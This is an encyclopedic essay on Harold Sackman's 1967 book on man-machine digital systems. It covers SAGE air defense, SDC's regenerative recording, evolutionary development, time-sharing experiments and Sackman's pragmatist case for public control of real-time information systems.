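# Harold Sackman's "Computers, System Science, and Evolving Society" (1967): argument and reception

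## The book, its author and the computer systems behind it

*Computers, System Science, and Evolving Society* (1967) is a book by Harold Sackman, a researcher at the System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica, California. John Wiley & Sons published the 638-page first edition in New York under the subtitle *The Challenge of Man-Machine Digital Systems*. A man-machine digital system is a set of people and digital computers organized to do one job together, such as air defense.

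The book came out of military computing, but Sackman's concern was wider. In December 1968 he presented "A public philosophy for real time information systems", published in the conference proceedings of the American Federation of Information Processing Societies, AFIPS (1968). He argued that computer systems able to control events as they happen were spreading from the military into civilian life, that society should develop them by continual experiment, and that the public should keep control of them. The paper ends by referring readers to the 1967 book for a longer treatment of some of these problems.

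Sackman had been working on such systems for some years. The phrase "man-machine digital systems" in his subtitle also appears in the title of an earlier article in the Journal of the ACM, *Investigation of Computer Operating Time and System Capacity for Man-Machine Digital Systems* (Sackman and Munson, 1964). Two years after that article, he was running controlled experiments on programmers at SDC. After the book he turned more openly to social questions, and *Computers and the problems of society* (Sackman and Borko, 1972) is a 575-page collection on the subject.

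By 1973 Sackman was publishing at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation from which SDC had split. *Preliminary Investigation of Real-World Problem Solving With and Without Computers* (Sackman, 1973) summarised a pilot study for the National Science Foundation. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) described an Air Force Academy trial with 415 cadets. In a polemic, *Computers and Human Problems*, Sackman (1973) accused computer professionals of avoiding human questions, and vendors of a "gentleman's agreement" to save money by leaving out user training and testing. The complaint makes more sense given that SDC, where he had worked, owed its existence to training and testing users.

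### From RAND's experiments to SDC

In August 1950 the psychologist John L. Kennedy proposed that RAND, a nonprofit corporation that did research for the US Air Force, study how groups of people behave when working with machines under stress. According to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of SDC, Kennedy and his colleagues then built a near-replica of the Air Force's radar station at Tacoma, Washington, in a room behind a billiard hall because RAND was short of space.

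The replica had no radar, so the researchers printed patterns of symbols on continuous paper, which moved forward inside a lit box every thirty seconds to imitate one sweep of a radar beam. Preparing the simulated traffic for one exercise of some 800 flights took 80,000 punched cards and 1,500 hours of manual and machine calculation. In June 1952 the researchers put 28 college students in the room as the air defense crew and kept raising the difficulty. The students continued to cope, and according to Baum they outperformed the professional crews the researchers had watched in the field.

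Baum attributes this to the training method. The whole team practised together, often and under pressure, against a realistic and growing threat. Immediately afterwards, the crew saw its results and discussed the team's performance without singling out individuals for criticism. Baum may well be right, but the comparison with professionals was loose, because they had not taken the same test, and the experimenters were hardly detached. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical study of the RAND work of 1952 to 1954, describes psychologists struggling to gain distance from their subjects because the simulation needed their constant intervention. Some of the improvement could have come from the psychologists' attention.

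The Air Force was persuaded anyway, and in August 1953 it contracted with RAND for a version that ordinary radar stations could use. In October 1954 it asked for the program at 150 sites. A second, larger job followed in April 1955, which was to write the computer programs for a new automated air defense network. RAND was an obvious candidate. It knew air defense, and M. O. Kappler, later SDC's first president, recalled that it employed more than a tenth of the talented programmers in the United States, or about twenty-five people.

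By 1956 a thousand people were working on these two projects, more than in all the rest of RAND. That October, RAND's trustees voted to move the work into a separate nonprofit corporation, SDC, which began formal operations in December 1957. SDC was therefore responsible from the start for both halves of a man-machine system. One part of the company wrote the programs, and another trained the crews who would use them.

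### How SAGE worked

The new network was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and American planners feared bombers arriving with little warning. The existing defense was a patchwork of about 150 radar stations and a corps of ground observers. Crews passed information by voice and plotted aircraft by hand. The Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the replacement, and IBM built its computers. Estimates of the total cost range from $4 billion to $12 billion, but the usual figure is $8 billion. SDC's programming accounted for about 2 percent of that.

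SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a direction center in a windowless concrete building. The first center began operating in 1958 at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey and covered the New York area. Baum describes such a center in enough detail to follow one aircraft through it.

When a radar picked up an aircraft, equipment converted the signal to digital form and sent it by telephone line to the AN/FSQ-7 computer at the direction center. The computer selected the relevant signals from all the radars in the sector, combined them into a track for each flight, and displayed the tracks on the operators' consoles. Each AN/FSQ-7 had 58,000 vacuum tubes, and each center had two of the computers so that one could take over if the other failed.

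The computer then tries to identify each aircraft by comparing its track with the flight plans on file. If an aircraft matches none of them, an operator must judge whether to treat it as unknown and whether a fighter should investigate. The operator points a light gun, a pistol-shaped device with a photocell, at the blip on the screen. Within seconds the computer displays the aircraft's altitude, speed and direction, and several points where an interceptor could meet it if it proved hostile.

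If the crew decided to act, the computer helped them choose a weapon and then steered it towards the target. Meanwhile, the center sent its picture of the sky to neighbouring sectors and to a combat center, which combined the pictures from several sectors. The North American Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs oversaw the whole system.

Every two and a half seconds the computer produced about two hundred types of display for around a hundred consoles, which a crew with plotting boards could not have matched. But it could not tell whether a blip without a flight plan was an attacker or an airliner whose flight plan had been mislaid, and a mistake either way could be disastrous. The designers therefore used the computer for calculation and left the critical decisions to people.

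This division of labour also meant that a single failure, such as a faulty track on the screen or a slow operator, could let a bomber through even if everything else worked. Testing the radar, the computer and the crew separately could not show whether the center as a whole could defend its sector, so SAGE could run simulated attacks on the same equipment that handled live traffic. This allowed the system to be used to test its own design.

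Baum writes that every SAGE site was in place by 1961, while IBM dates full deployment to 1963. The network stayed in service until January 1984. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, American planners turned their attention to missiles, which SAGE could not deal with.

### What Sackman meant by real time

Baum uses "real time" in an engineer's sense: the SAGE computer processed and displayed radar data within split seconds of its arrival. Sackman's use of the term was more demanding. His paper in the AFIPS proceedings defines a real time information system by three conditions:

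1. The system continually senses selected changes in some part of the world and responds to them. In SAGE these were the movements of aircraft.
2. It responds in such a way, and soon enough, that it can control some events while they are still going on. In SAGE this meant sending an interceptor to meet a bomber in flight.
3. It performs at least at some minimum acceptable level, and continual testing and study of the results establish whether it does.

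The third condition accounts for much of the difference between Sackman's definition of a real time system and an engineer's. Sackman judged the whole arrangement of people and machines by its effect on events outside. An engineer would say that a computer drawing perfect tracks instantly was running in real time. If the direction center using it never stopped anything, though, the center would not be a real time system by Sackman's definition.

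Sackman pointed out that the definition "does not mention computers". In principle, it covers any system organised to sense its surroundings and respond to them effectively by some standard. The old radar station at Tacoma fits the first two conditions well enough. Its crew watched the sky and directed fighters using telephones, plotting boards and their own judgment. Whether it was effective is doubtful, since Baum describes the protection from manual air defense as "marginal" at best. Computers let such a system take in far more information and act on it sooner. For Sackman, this link between information and action gave real time control its political meaning.

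The definition covers even a room full of people with telephones, so it could be criticized for covering everything. Sackman anticipated this objection and explained that the definition excludes activities that never try to control present events and those that try but fail.

His leading example of failure is SAGE. If a direction center detects a hostile bomber, computes its track correctly and displays it at once, the interceptor may still arrive a minute after the bomb has fallen. The computer was fast enough, but SAGE has not destroyed the bomber before it reached its target. To that extent, Sackman wrote, the system has slipped back into a non-real time mode, since it no longer controls the event it was meant to control. He gave the same verdict on the airline reservation system SABRE, which IBM describes as a spin-off from SAGE, for a case where erroneous manual entries swamp it. The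 system as a whole fails in that case even though the trouble starts with people.

This definition makes real time a matter of degree, and it leaves much to whoever sets the standard because it doesn't specify how effective a system must be. Stopping nine bombers in ten might sound effective, but the tenth could carry an atomic bomb. The definition also ties the label to a particular threat, so the same computers, running at the same speed, could be part of a real time system against bombers but not against missiles. Because the Soviet attack never came, the evidence that SAGE met its standard had to come largely from exercises, whose value depended on how realistically they simulated the enemy.

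### Batch processing

Activities that do not attempt to control present events include studies of the past, plans for the future and most batch processing. In batch processing, a user submits a complete job, the computer runs it when its turn comes, and the user gets the results later without being able to intervene along the way. Sackman regarded such work as preparation. RAND's punched cards are an example, though not one he used. The long calculations behind an exercise produced the simulated flights on which a crew learned to control real ones, but the calculations themselves did not control any aircraft.

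Sackman had some evidence of how much the delay in batch work hinders the person waiting. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (1966), Sackman, Erikson and Grant asked twelve experienced programmers to find and fix the errors in two programs of their own. Each programmer fixed one program online, at a terminal of SDC's time-sharing system, which switched between many users so quickly that each seemed to have the computer to themselves. For the other program, they had to submit written instructions and wait two hours for each result, as if they were using a batch computer center.

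Programmers finished faster online, averaging 34.5 hours against 50.2 offline on the harder program, which solved algebraic equations. On the easier one, which found a path through a maze, they averaged 4.0 hours online against 12.3 offline. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the hours include time spent waiting, so some of the gap follows directly from the two-hour rule. The programmers also differed greatly in speed, with the slowest taking 28 times as long as the fastest to fix the algebra program. The online advantage was not statistically significant in the raw figures, and became significant only after the researchers transformed the scores and adjusted for each person's coding skill. A second experiment, with nine trainees, also favoured working online.

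Offline work appeared to use less computer time, by roughly 17 to 28 percent on the two programs, but the study had so few programmers that the difference could have been due to chance. The possible saving mattered because critics of time-sharing argued that it wasted expensive computer time, while supporters replied that it saved the time of programmers, who were also expensive. Sackman and colleagues complained that hardly anyone had tested these claims by experiment.

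## System science and the evolutionary development of large computer systems

System science, as Sackman used the term, is the study and practice of designing, testing and improving whole systems of people and machines. In his December 1968 paper in the AFIPS proceedings, he describes a system as passing through definition, design, production, installation and operation, with "test and evaluation occurring at all stages". Testing therefore continues while the system is in use.

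Sackman wanted experiments on systems in operation, with their real crews, equipment and deadlines, and he thought neither of the neighbouring fields did this work. In "Time-sharing versus batch processing", published in the proceedings of the 1968 AFIPS spring conference, he complained that computer scientists had not vigorously pursued experiments on how people use computers. Laboratory psychologists did experiment on people, but they usually took a task out of its setting to hold everything else constant.

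Experimenters have less control in the field than in a laboratory. If a direction center performs better in June than in May, the new program may be responsible, but so may lighter air traffic or a better-rested crew. Sackman thought field experiments were worth this loss of control because some facts about a large system can be discovered only while it is running.

### Why a complete specification was out of reach

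Evolutionary development means changing a system's design step by step in response to tests and experience in use. In his 1963 and 1968 papers, Sackman gave two reasons for it, ignorance and change.

SAGE and the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo spaceflights were attempts to do things nobody had done before. Sackman argued in December 1968 that their builders could meet their timetables only by experimenting rapidly and boldly as they went. *Chronicles as a Regenerative Recording, System Testing, and Analysis Concept for SAGE* (Sackman, 1963), an SDC memorandum, had made the similar point that the interesting results in a test of a whole computer program are the faults and the level of performance that the programmer could not predict.

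The system's surroundings also change while people are building and using it. The best evidence is *Systems Management Applied to Large Computer Programs in BUIC III* (1969), a review that SDC employees Searle, Rosove and Sydow wrote for the Air Force. It calls constant change SAGE's most distinguishing characteristic and lists new weapons, equipment and military doctrine among the causes. By 1962 SAGE was running the ninth model of its program. New versions later appeared three or four times a year, and each went through analysis, design, development, testing and installation. The review traces the concept of "evolutionary development" to this experience, so Sackman was defending a principle that people around SAGE already shared.

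A prototype can show designers how a program will behave, and they may then be able to write a full specification. But designers in 1955 could not have learned from a prototype which weapons the Air Force would buy in 1962. Change is therefore a stronger reason than the designers' initial ignorance to keep testing and redesigning a system for as long as it is in service.

Sackman proposed using the working system as its own test bed, as SAGE did with its simulated attacks. He called such a computer complex a "built-in laboratory". The arrangement saves building a separate laboratory, but it risks having the people who run the system evaluate their own work.

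### Regenerative recording

SAGE already had recording programs, but they saved only selected data, such as the history of tracks and weapons, so analysts could not retrieve anything else later. In 1961 J. Munson of SDC designed a program called Chronicles that saved everything going into the computer. With a complete set of inputs, SDC could have the computer regenerate its outputs, which is why Sackman called the method regenerative recording.

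At the start of a run, Chronicles copied the computer's permanent tables to magnetic tape to record the starting conditions. About every five seconds after that, it copied all new inputs: the operators' switch actions, radar data, punched cards, messages from other sites and the time. This filled one or two tapes an hour. Moving a word to tape took 325 microseconds, but the computer could continue its air defense work during all but six of them, so recording added only about 2 percent to its operating time.

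To replay the run, an analyst restored the starting tables and fed the inputs back in their original order, so the program repeated the same steps. The analyst could attach another recording program to extract some of the output, study it, and run the tape again to extract something else. The analyst could also alter the inputs or the program and see how the results changed.

Chronicles gave SDC back much of the control that field experiments lack. Ordinarily, comparing two versions of the SAGE program meant returning to the same sector for another live exercise, by which time the crew and conditions would have changed. With Chronicles, SDC could take the tape of one air battle from Model 8 of the program, including more than 6,000 switch actions by military operators, run it through Model 9, and compare how long each model took to process the same events.

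Sackman explained the gain with the formula for the standard error of the difference between two averages:

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2r₁₂σ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the runs. If two field exercises have nothing in common, the correlation is zero and both errors count in full. In a perfect replay, σ₁ equals σ₂ and the correlation is 1, so the expression is zero and any remaining difference must be due to the program. But this applies only to the battle on the tape, and the difference might change in another battle with more aircraft or heavier jamming.

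The formula did not fully hold in practice. When SDC ran the Model 8 tape through Model 9, switch-action alarms increased and interceptor tracking got worse, and programmers had to alter several parts of the software to get an acceptable rerun. Sackman still considered the timing comparison valid, and the extra programming cost far less than another field test. Even a replay through the original program could differ slightly from the live run, because Chronicles missed some of the timing information.

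The tapes were easier to use when nobody wanted to change anything. SDC analysts took about 50,000 console actions from the same field tests and worked out how often operators at each type of console used each type of switch. They had not planned this study, but switch processing turned out to be critical during the tests, and without the tapes the data would have been lost. They also reran the tape from the Duluth sector to count the alarms that operators' mistakes had set off, for little more than the price of the computer time.

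Sackman suggested further uses for regenerative recording without having studied their feasibility. After an exercise, a crew could watch its own actions again at its consoles. If SAGE recorded continuously, commanders could reconstruct a false alarm, and programmers could reproduce a fault that had appeared once and vanished. He wanted designers to include it in any real-time system from the start. He admitted that it was wasteful for an investigator who knew beforehand which data to collect, and that someone would have to keep the tapes compatible with each new version of the program.

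A more basic limit is that the operators on the tape cannot react to a new program. If Model 9 displayed a bomber ten seconds earlier than Model 8, the recorded operator would still press the switch at the same time as before. This does not matter when SDC is measuring processing speed, but it would have to put people back at the consoles to find out whether an earlier display helps a crew stop the bomber. Chronicles thus made SAGE an excellent laboratory for testing its computer program, but a much poorer one for studying the man-machine system that Sackman cared about.

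### Fixed stages, specifications and reviews

The main alternative to evolutionary development was to settle the requirements first and then work through fixed stages. Benington (1956), in *Production of Large Computer Programs*, described nine of them, based on his work at the Lincoln Laboratory, where he had helped to produce the SAGE programs:

1. Engineers and the eventual user draw up an operational plan.
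2. Operational specifications define what the system must do, treating the computer and its program as a black box.
3. Program specifications divide the work among subprograms.
4. Coding specifications define each subprogram in detail.
5. Programmers write the code.
6. They test each subprogram by itself.
7. They assemble the program and test it, first with simulated inputs and then with live ones.
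8. They try it out in its operational setting, a phase called shakedown.
9. The whole system undergoes evaluation.

Benington estimated that a program of 100,000 instructions would take 130 man-years of engineering, excluding the first stage and the last two. Specifications accounted for 70 of those man-years, testing for 50, and coding for only 10. With overheads and computer time, the estimated cost was about $5.5 million, or $55 an instruction.

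Benington did not expect the stages to run strictly in order. Coding exposed inconsistencies that sent people back to the specifications, and he accepted that testing could only sample the conditions a large program would meet. In a foreword to the 1983 reprint, he added an important step that his 1956 account had left out: his group had built a prototype of 35,000 instructions before the main programming began. The prototype performed the bare functions of air defense, and twenty people understood it in detail.

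He now thought it dangerous to write specifications without that kind of knowledge, like specifying a rocket engine before measuring how liquid hydrogen burns. He wrote that his group's biggest mistake had been to jump from the prototype to a program of more than 100,000 instructions. He estimated that moving the prototype to the new computer almost unchanged, and evolving it from there, would have halved the cost of the software.

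Benington does not explain how he reached that figure, and he made the estimate almost thirty years later. The estimate is still striking because he credited SAGE's relative success to engineering discipline. He had some reason for that view, since the first program was about a year late but dozens of later modifications were at most several weeks late.

The Air Force tried a stricter form of staged development on BUIC III, the backup system for SAGE. In 1963 the Defense Department had proposed that contractors define performance, cost and schedule before the main development of any large military system. SDC's staff could not see how anyone would identify the parts of a large program early enough to price them. The Air Force still adapted its methods for managing equipment to computer programs, and first applied them broadly on BUIC III. SDC had to write a specification of requirements,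 submit its designs to formal reviews, demonstrate parts of the program in preliminary tests, and describe the finished product in a second specification.

The preliminary tests were expensive and unpopular. For the main air defense program, SDC was supposed to verify about 2,500 "reactions" that the specification required. It held 35 test sessions between September 1966 and February 1968, most of them rehearsed demonstrations for visiting Air Force staff. The specification began at 2,192 pages, and by late 1968 SDC had issued 5,762 pages of changes, so a component could pass its test and then have to meet different requirements. Searle and colleagues concluded that three or four well-chosen sessions would have been enough.

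The reviews were more useful. At the first design review, in January 1966, the program's expected cycle time, the time it needed to run through its tasks once, was longer than the specified minimum. This prompted a study, which found that processing radar data would take much too long, and SDC redesigned that part. But the program was still too slow when it first received live inputs. The equipment interrupted its control program so often that handling a single device took about 70 percent of the operating time. Earlier tests had missed this because they did not reproduce the live traffic. The episode is good evidence for Sackman's view that a system needs to be tested as a whole and in operation.

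It also shows how experience can mislead. SAGE's cycle normally took 15.7 seconds but sometimes stretched to between 20 and 30 with no apparent harm, and experienced staff coped by cutting the amount of radar data. Searle and colleagues think this history encouraged a "mental euphoria" about timing among BUIC III's developers. Those developers had learned from SAGE to tolerate a fault that they might otherwise have looked for.

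Fixed stages work badly when the people writing the specification do not yet know what they need or how the program will behave. Evolutionary development, however, leaves a buyer without a firm price, a delivery date or a clear test of whether the job is finished. BUIC III's formal procedures for approving and recording changes helped with this, since SDC kept track of as many as three versions at once. Searle and colleagues blamed the testing problems on misapplied rules and considered the rules themselves mostly sound. They belonged to the SDC group whose earlier work had produced most of those rules, so they were not neutral.

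The evolutionary approach later won support in the defense industry. *Command & Control (C2) Systems Acquisition Study* (1982), which the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association sent to the Defense Department, found the approach appropriate for most command and control systems that support decision-making.

### Experiments on time-sharing and batch processing

Sackman wanted the same kind of evidence for the dispute over time-sharing and batch processing. His spring 1968 paper in the AFIPS proceedings reviews the five experiments he could find, which had 212 subjects in total. Two were SDC experiments from 1966, one on trainees, which he lists under Erikson, and one on experienced programmers, which he lists under Grant and Sackman. The others were by Gold at MIT, by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig, and by Smith at Stanford.

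The table gives Sackman's summary. A ratio of 1.6 to 1 for time-sharing means that batch users needed 1.6 times as much.

| Study | Subjects | Design | Human time | Computer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erikson | 9 trainees | Two problems, one in each mode; simulated batch | 1.9 to 1 for time-sharing | 3.4 to 1 for time-sharing |
| Gold | 60 students | Two matched groups running a simulated building business | 1.2 to 1 for time-sharing | 5.7 to 1 for batch |
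| Grant and Sackman | 12 experienced programmers | Two problems, one in each mode; simulated batch with a two-hour wait | 1.6 to 1 for time-sharing | 1.4 to 1 for batch |
| Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig | 4 students | Four problems, with modes and order balanced across subjects | 2.1 to 1 for batch | 1.1 to 1 for time-sharing |
| Smith | 127 students | Two problems with results in minutes, two with the normal wait | 1.2 to 1 for the fast service | 1.5 to 1 for the normal service |

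Sackman concluded that time-sharing, or something like it, saved human time in four of the five studies. He put the median saving at roughly 25 percent, although the underlying figures give about 20. Computer time showed no consistent pattern. He thought people on time-sharing probably used extra computer time to save their own, by trying out programs that a batch user would first have checked at a desk.

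The count of four is arguably too high, because Smith's students spent slightly longer preparing their programs and runs with the fast service. The ratio in its favour seems to come from the number of days they took to finish, 3.0 against 3.7. Time-sharing also took fewer days in the study by Schatzoff and colleagues, 29.5 against 46 for batch, even though the students put in about twice as many hours. Those four students had learned to program in batch and kept their old habits. Erikson's trainees used a language designed for time-sharing even when they worked in batch, which gave time-sharing an advantage.

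Only Gold measured how well people did the job. His students chose rules for running a small building firm in a simulated market, and those on time-sharing made an average profit of $1,404, compared with $1,215 for the batch group. Independent ratings of the students' written reports also suggested that the time-sharing group understood the problem better. Such a difference could matter more than a few hours saved.

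Sackman was frank about the weaknesses of the evidence. Smith's fast service was quick batch processing without the interaction of time-sharing, and Smith reported no tests of statistical significance. Only Grant and Sackman kept the batch waiting time constant, which made the experiment better controlled but the service less realistic. It was often unclear whether subjects worked while they waited. Most subjects were students or trainees, and all worked alone on set problems. The experiments were therefore closer to the laboratory psychology that Sackman found too narrow than to tests of a whole system in use.

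He hoped regenerative recording would help here too, by letting researchers replay everything that passed between a user and the computer. He refers readers to the 1967 book for that technique and for a framework for comparing how users perform. He cites separate reports and articles for the five experiments, so it is unclear whether the book covers any of them. Two of the articles appeared in May and August 1967, so the book is less likely to include those.

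In the three smaller studies, the differences between individuals were larger than those between time-sharing and batch processing. The 28-to-1 gap that SDC had reported in 1966 combined results from people working online and offline. Within a single mode, the slowest of the experienced programmers took between 6 and 14 times as long as the fastest to fix the same program. Among Erikson's trainees, the ratio was between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1.

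These ratios exaggerate the contrast because they compare the best and worst individuals, while the figures for time-sharing and batch compare averages. One very slow programmer can double the ratio with far less effect on the average. Even so, the differences are large beside a 20 percent saving from time-sharing. Sackman thought they probably mattered more than the choice of operating system, and wrote that virtually nothing was known about them. A computer center might have gained more by finding out why some of its programmers were slow than by changing how they accessed the computer.

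## Real time, pragmatism and public control of computers

Sackman wanted to extend the experimental approach from air defense and computer centers to schools, elections and government. He argued for this in a December 1968 paper in the AFIPS proceedings, proposing a new kind of science and a philosophy to guide it. The 1967 book covers some of the same ground. In *Evolution and Revolution*, an essay on social change, Edmund Byrne cites the book's definition of "real time science" on page 617 and its pages on the philosophy of science, and remarks on its "pragmatist overtones".

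### Real time science

Real time science is Sackman's name for experimental science aimed at controlling real events as they occur. In the 1968 paper he contrasted it with the usual idea of science as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. A real time scientist tries to find out how things work in order to act on them for human purposes. Laboratory experiments and abstract theory serve only as preparation for dealing with events outside the laboratory.

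The new science would borrow all its methods. Sackman called it "broadly eclectic", meaning that its practitioners should use any experimental discipline that helps a system perform better. Improving a SAGE direction center might require radar engineering one month and psychology the next. He described the work as "jazz-like", because a team has to improvise when something unplanned happens.

Sackman defended real time science against the charge of being too broad by pointing to what it excludes, as he had with his definition of a real time system. This defense works for systems, since one can check whether the interceptor reached the bomber in time, but it is less convincing for the science. A doctor who compares two treatments on real patients to control a disease seems to be doing real time science, and doctors did this without the name. Much of social policy also moves too slowly to count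 as real time. A city that changes how it teaches reading may have to wait ten years to learn whether the children find better jobs. By then its researchers are analysing the past, which Sackman classed as non-real time. The concept has some content, but it suits air defense much better than education.

### Peirce, James and Dewey

Sackman did not think real time science needed a new philosophy, because American pragmatism already supplied one. Pragmatists judge ideas by their tested consequences.

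Sackman took from Charles Peirce the view that the meaning of a statement lies in its conceivable practical consequences, including what it lets people do about future events. On this view, calling a radar blip hostile means, roughly, that the aircraft will attack unless someone stops it. Investigators establish whether a statement is true by testing its consequences, correcting it and testing again. Sackman saw this as the union of knowledge and action that he wanted from real time science.

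William James extended the pragmatic test from science to all human experience. He also rejected the "block universe", whose structure is fixed in advance, in favor of a "pluriverse" whose parts are only loosely connected. Sackman thought this pluralism allowed for any number of real time sciences, each adapted to the systems it served.

Sackman took his politics from John Dewey, who believed that science and technology were changing society so fast that people had to keep rebuilding their institutions, and should do so by experiment. Dewey thought it useful to find out how well an institution works, since it is neither true nor false. Sackman considered this a remarkable anticipation of system science. He also quoted a long passage from Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that looks forward to a public that understands the consequences of industrial society and can discuss them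 freely. Sackman suggested that computers might at last bring this about.

Sackman ended the paper by matching pragmatist ideas to newer ones. In his account, Peirce's "knowledge of consequences" had become real time feedback, James's "cash-value" had become "system payoff", and Dewey's social inquiry had evolved into system and cost-benefit analysis. These matches are too neat. Peirce's model was the long advance of science, in which a later generation can correct a mistake, whereas a SAGE crew had only minutes to correct one. And a few experts can do a cost-benefit analysis in private, which is nearly the opposite of what Dewey had in mind.

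Sackman wrote that the early pragmatists could defend social experiments in principle but could not point to any real ones. He thought computers and system science had changed that. Computers could collect and analyse social data while an experiment was still running, and organising an activity as a formal system gave the experimenters something definite to alter and measure. His main examples were SAGE and manned spaceflight but, unlike a society, both projects had a single customer with a clear goal.

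### The argument for public control

Sackman's political argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Real time systems turn information into power.
2. In a democracy, that power belongs to the public.
3. Nobody can know beforehand which checks on it will work.
4. Society must therefore experiment openly, with citizens as both experimenters and subjects.

Information power is the social power held by whoever controls systems that turn information directly into action. Sackman argued that books and films kept knowledge apart from action. Radio and television spread knowledge faster but still had no direct link to action. In a real time system, the people who watch events can also intervene in them, as a SAGE crew could when it sent a fighter after a bomber on its screens.

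The point about SAGE is right, but governments controlled people with paper tax rolls and police files long before they had computers. Computers made this control faster and extended its reach. Sackman also predicted that real time control would inevitably follow computer-accessible information. He gave no real argument for this, and a library can put its catalogue on a computer without gaining any control over its readers. The danger comes from organisations that can act on the information they store. Westin's *Information Technology in a Democracy* (1971) includes a chapter with the same title as Sackman's paper, in a part on "control technology".

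Sackman called information power "ultimately a public trust" because the public is the source of power in a democracy. Under this principle, the people who run the systems should answer to the public, whoever owns them. He left open who should own the information utility, a proposed public computer service that would supply information much as other utilities supply water or electricity. It might charge by the amount used or be free, like radio, and taxpayers, private companies or both might fund it. He also asked where public information ends and private information begins.

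A later conference on the subject made little more progress. *Community Information Utilities* (Parker, Boehm and Sackman, 1972) reports that the participants agreed that the service should be a true public utility, that everyone had a right to public information, and that anyone who wanted a terminal should have one free. They disagreed over who would own the utility and who would manage the public files, which were the most important questions because the owner and the file managers would hold the information power.

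Sackman expected experiment to find the right checks for a reason similar to his case for evolutionary development. If the designers of SAGE could not specify the whole system beforehand, the designers of new democratic procedures probably cannot either. "Doctrinaire solutions are no match for systematic social experiment", he wrote. But people know much more about abuses of power than anyone in 1955 knew about automated air defense. Sackman relied on this knowledge when he recommended checks and balances, a "time-honored method", and spoke of pouring "new real time wine into old democratic bottles". Nobody needs an experiment to see that a police force should not be the only judge of complaints about its own files. Experiments would be more useful for the details, such as which complaints procedure people can actually use.

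Sackman treated the citizen as both experimenter and subject, reasoning that when the public authorises a change in its own society, the change is "self-change". This is true of the public as a whole but not of each person in it. If 60 percent of a town votes to try a new system, the other 40 percent become subjects in an experiment they voted against, and most of them cannot easily leave. Not knowing the right checks is also a poor reason to experiment when a mistake would be permanent. A town can drop an unpopular voting system after a year, but it cannot take back private records that it has released. Sackman's preference for starting with prototypes makes such accidents smaller, though they could still harm the people whose records are released.

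### Testing values

Sackman expected another objection from most behaviorists and from logical positivists, philosophers who thought unverifiable statements had no factual meaning. They would say that experiment belongs in natural science, and that anyone who extends it to democracy or education enters a realm of values where scientific statements are impossible. He answered that this would keep scientific method inside a "scientific priesthood". He argued that people can state values as hypotheses, define them in measurable terms, and test them.

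Researchers could turn the belief that frequent electronic voting is good for democracy into predictions, for example that more residents will vote and that officials will answer complaints sooner. They could then introduce the system in some towns and compare those towns with others. This would be better than arguing in the abstract, and people sometimes give up a value when they see its consequences.

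But turnout might rise by a tenth while the council starts to neglect a neighbourhood that always loses the vote. Even if the researchers measured both effects perfectly, they might not know whether the experiment had succeeded, because that depends on how much turnout matters compared with fair treatment. A pragmatist could reply that people should test the choice of measure like any other hypothesis. But they would need a second measure to test it, and someone would have to choose that one too. SAGE's engineers largely avoided this problem because the Air Force had told them what the system was for.

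Sackman's reply to the positivists defends social experiments against the charge that they are meaningless, but it does not settle who chooses the measure of success. He came close to this question when he asked "who evaluates the evaluators", and his proposals partly answer it. Experimenters would publish their results, rival groups would run competing experiments, and the public would approve changes itself or through agencies that it appointed and monitored. This answer is sensible but political. It gives the public the final word because the society is a democracy, and no experiment has shown that the public should have it. The answer also becomes circular when the experiment is about voting, since the public would have to use one voting procedure to decide whether another is better.

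In a paper in the AFIPS proceedings, Sackman's SDC colleague P. E. Rosove quotes page 531 of the 1967 book, where Sackman foresees computer-based educational systems that continually experiment on their own operations to improve their design. In Rosove's version, the teacher receives an analysis almost as soon as a lesson ends, showing which students had trouble with which parts. The teacher changes those parts and tries the lesson again with the same students or a comparable group. Rosove attributes students' failure to the system, which the teacher keeps revising until they reach "a pre-established criterion of learning success".

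The idea is humane, but its value depends on the criterion. If the criterion is a test score, the teacher will end up with a lesson that is good at raising test scores. Rosove also warned that insecure teachers do not welcome supervisors who monitor their classes. An experimenter who is also a subject has something to lose from an honest result, and teachers are unlikely to be the only people who feel threatened by that.

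### Utilities, electronic polls and lifelong education

Sackman wanted to begin with prototype information utilities. Their operators would test different ways for people to use computers in managing social information. Everyone could see and debate the results, and the public or its agencies would decide which improvements to adopt in the next version.

Citizens would also use the new services to watch their elected officials. They could vote more often and give their opinions on important issues in electronic polls. Sackman saw a danger that officials might fall under the excessive control of "a fickle and changeable public", producing a more virulent form of the tyranny of the majority that Alexis de Tocqueville had described in the 1830s. He wrote that greater power would mean more work and responsibility for the public and its representatives.

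Sackman's remedy was to balance shifting majorities and minorities, and to find the right balance by experiment. But a minority needs some protections that a majority cannot vote away, and those would have to be exempt from the continual experiment. Speed is another problem. An air defense crew should respond quickly, but an official who follows every poll could never carry out a policy whose drawbacks come in its first year and whose benefits come in its third.

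Sackman applied the idea of checks and balances to information systems. Systems would compete with one another, and there would be further checks between the public and the managers, operators and users of each system. Designers would provide for public participation from the start, and citizens would get "real, not rigged choices".

Sackman's scheme for public control of computers assumes very active citizens. He proposed lifelong education "in real time", meaning that people would learn what they needed when a problem arose. They would also help select experiments, judge the results and apply them. He acknowledged that this required more participation than any democracy had achieved, including the city-states of ancient Greece. Many people with a job and children would probably decline. The enthusiasts who remained could themselves become the kind of small elite that the scheme was supposed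 to prevent.

### Churchman's doubts

C. West Churchman of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke in the same conference session as Sackman and was less sure that anyone should build these systems. Churchman (1968), in *Real Time Systems and Public Information*, asked whether it was feasible to inform the public about policy, and the government about public opinion, faster and more accurately. He then asked whether either would be desirable and contrasted two views of the matter.

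An optimist sees citizens as pursuing their own goals, which often conflict, and the government as trying to resolve those conflicts fairly. Citizens therefore need to know what the government plans, and their representatives need to know how those plans will affect them. A good information system meets both needs, so it is worth building, provided a vast educational program teaches people to value information.

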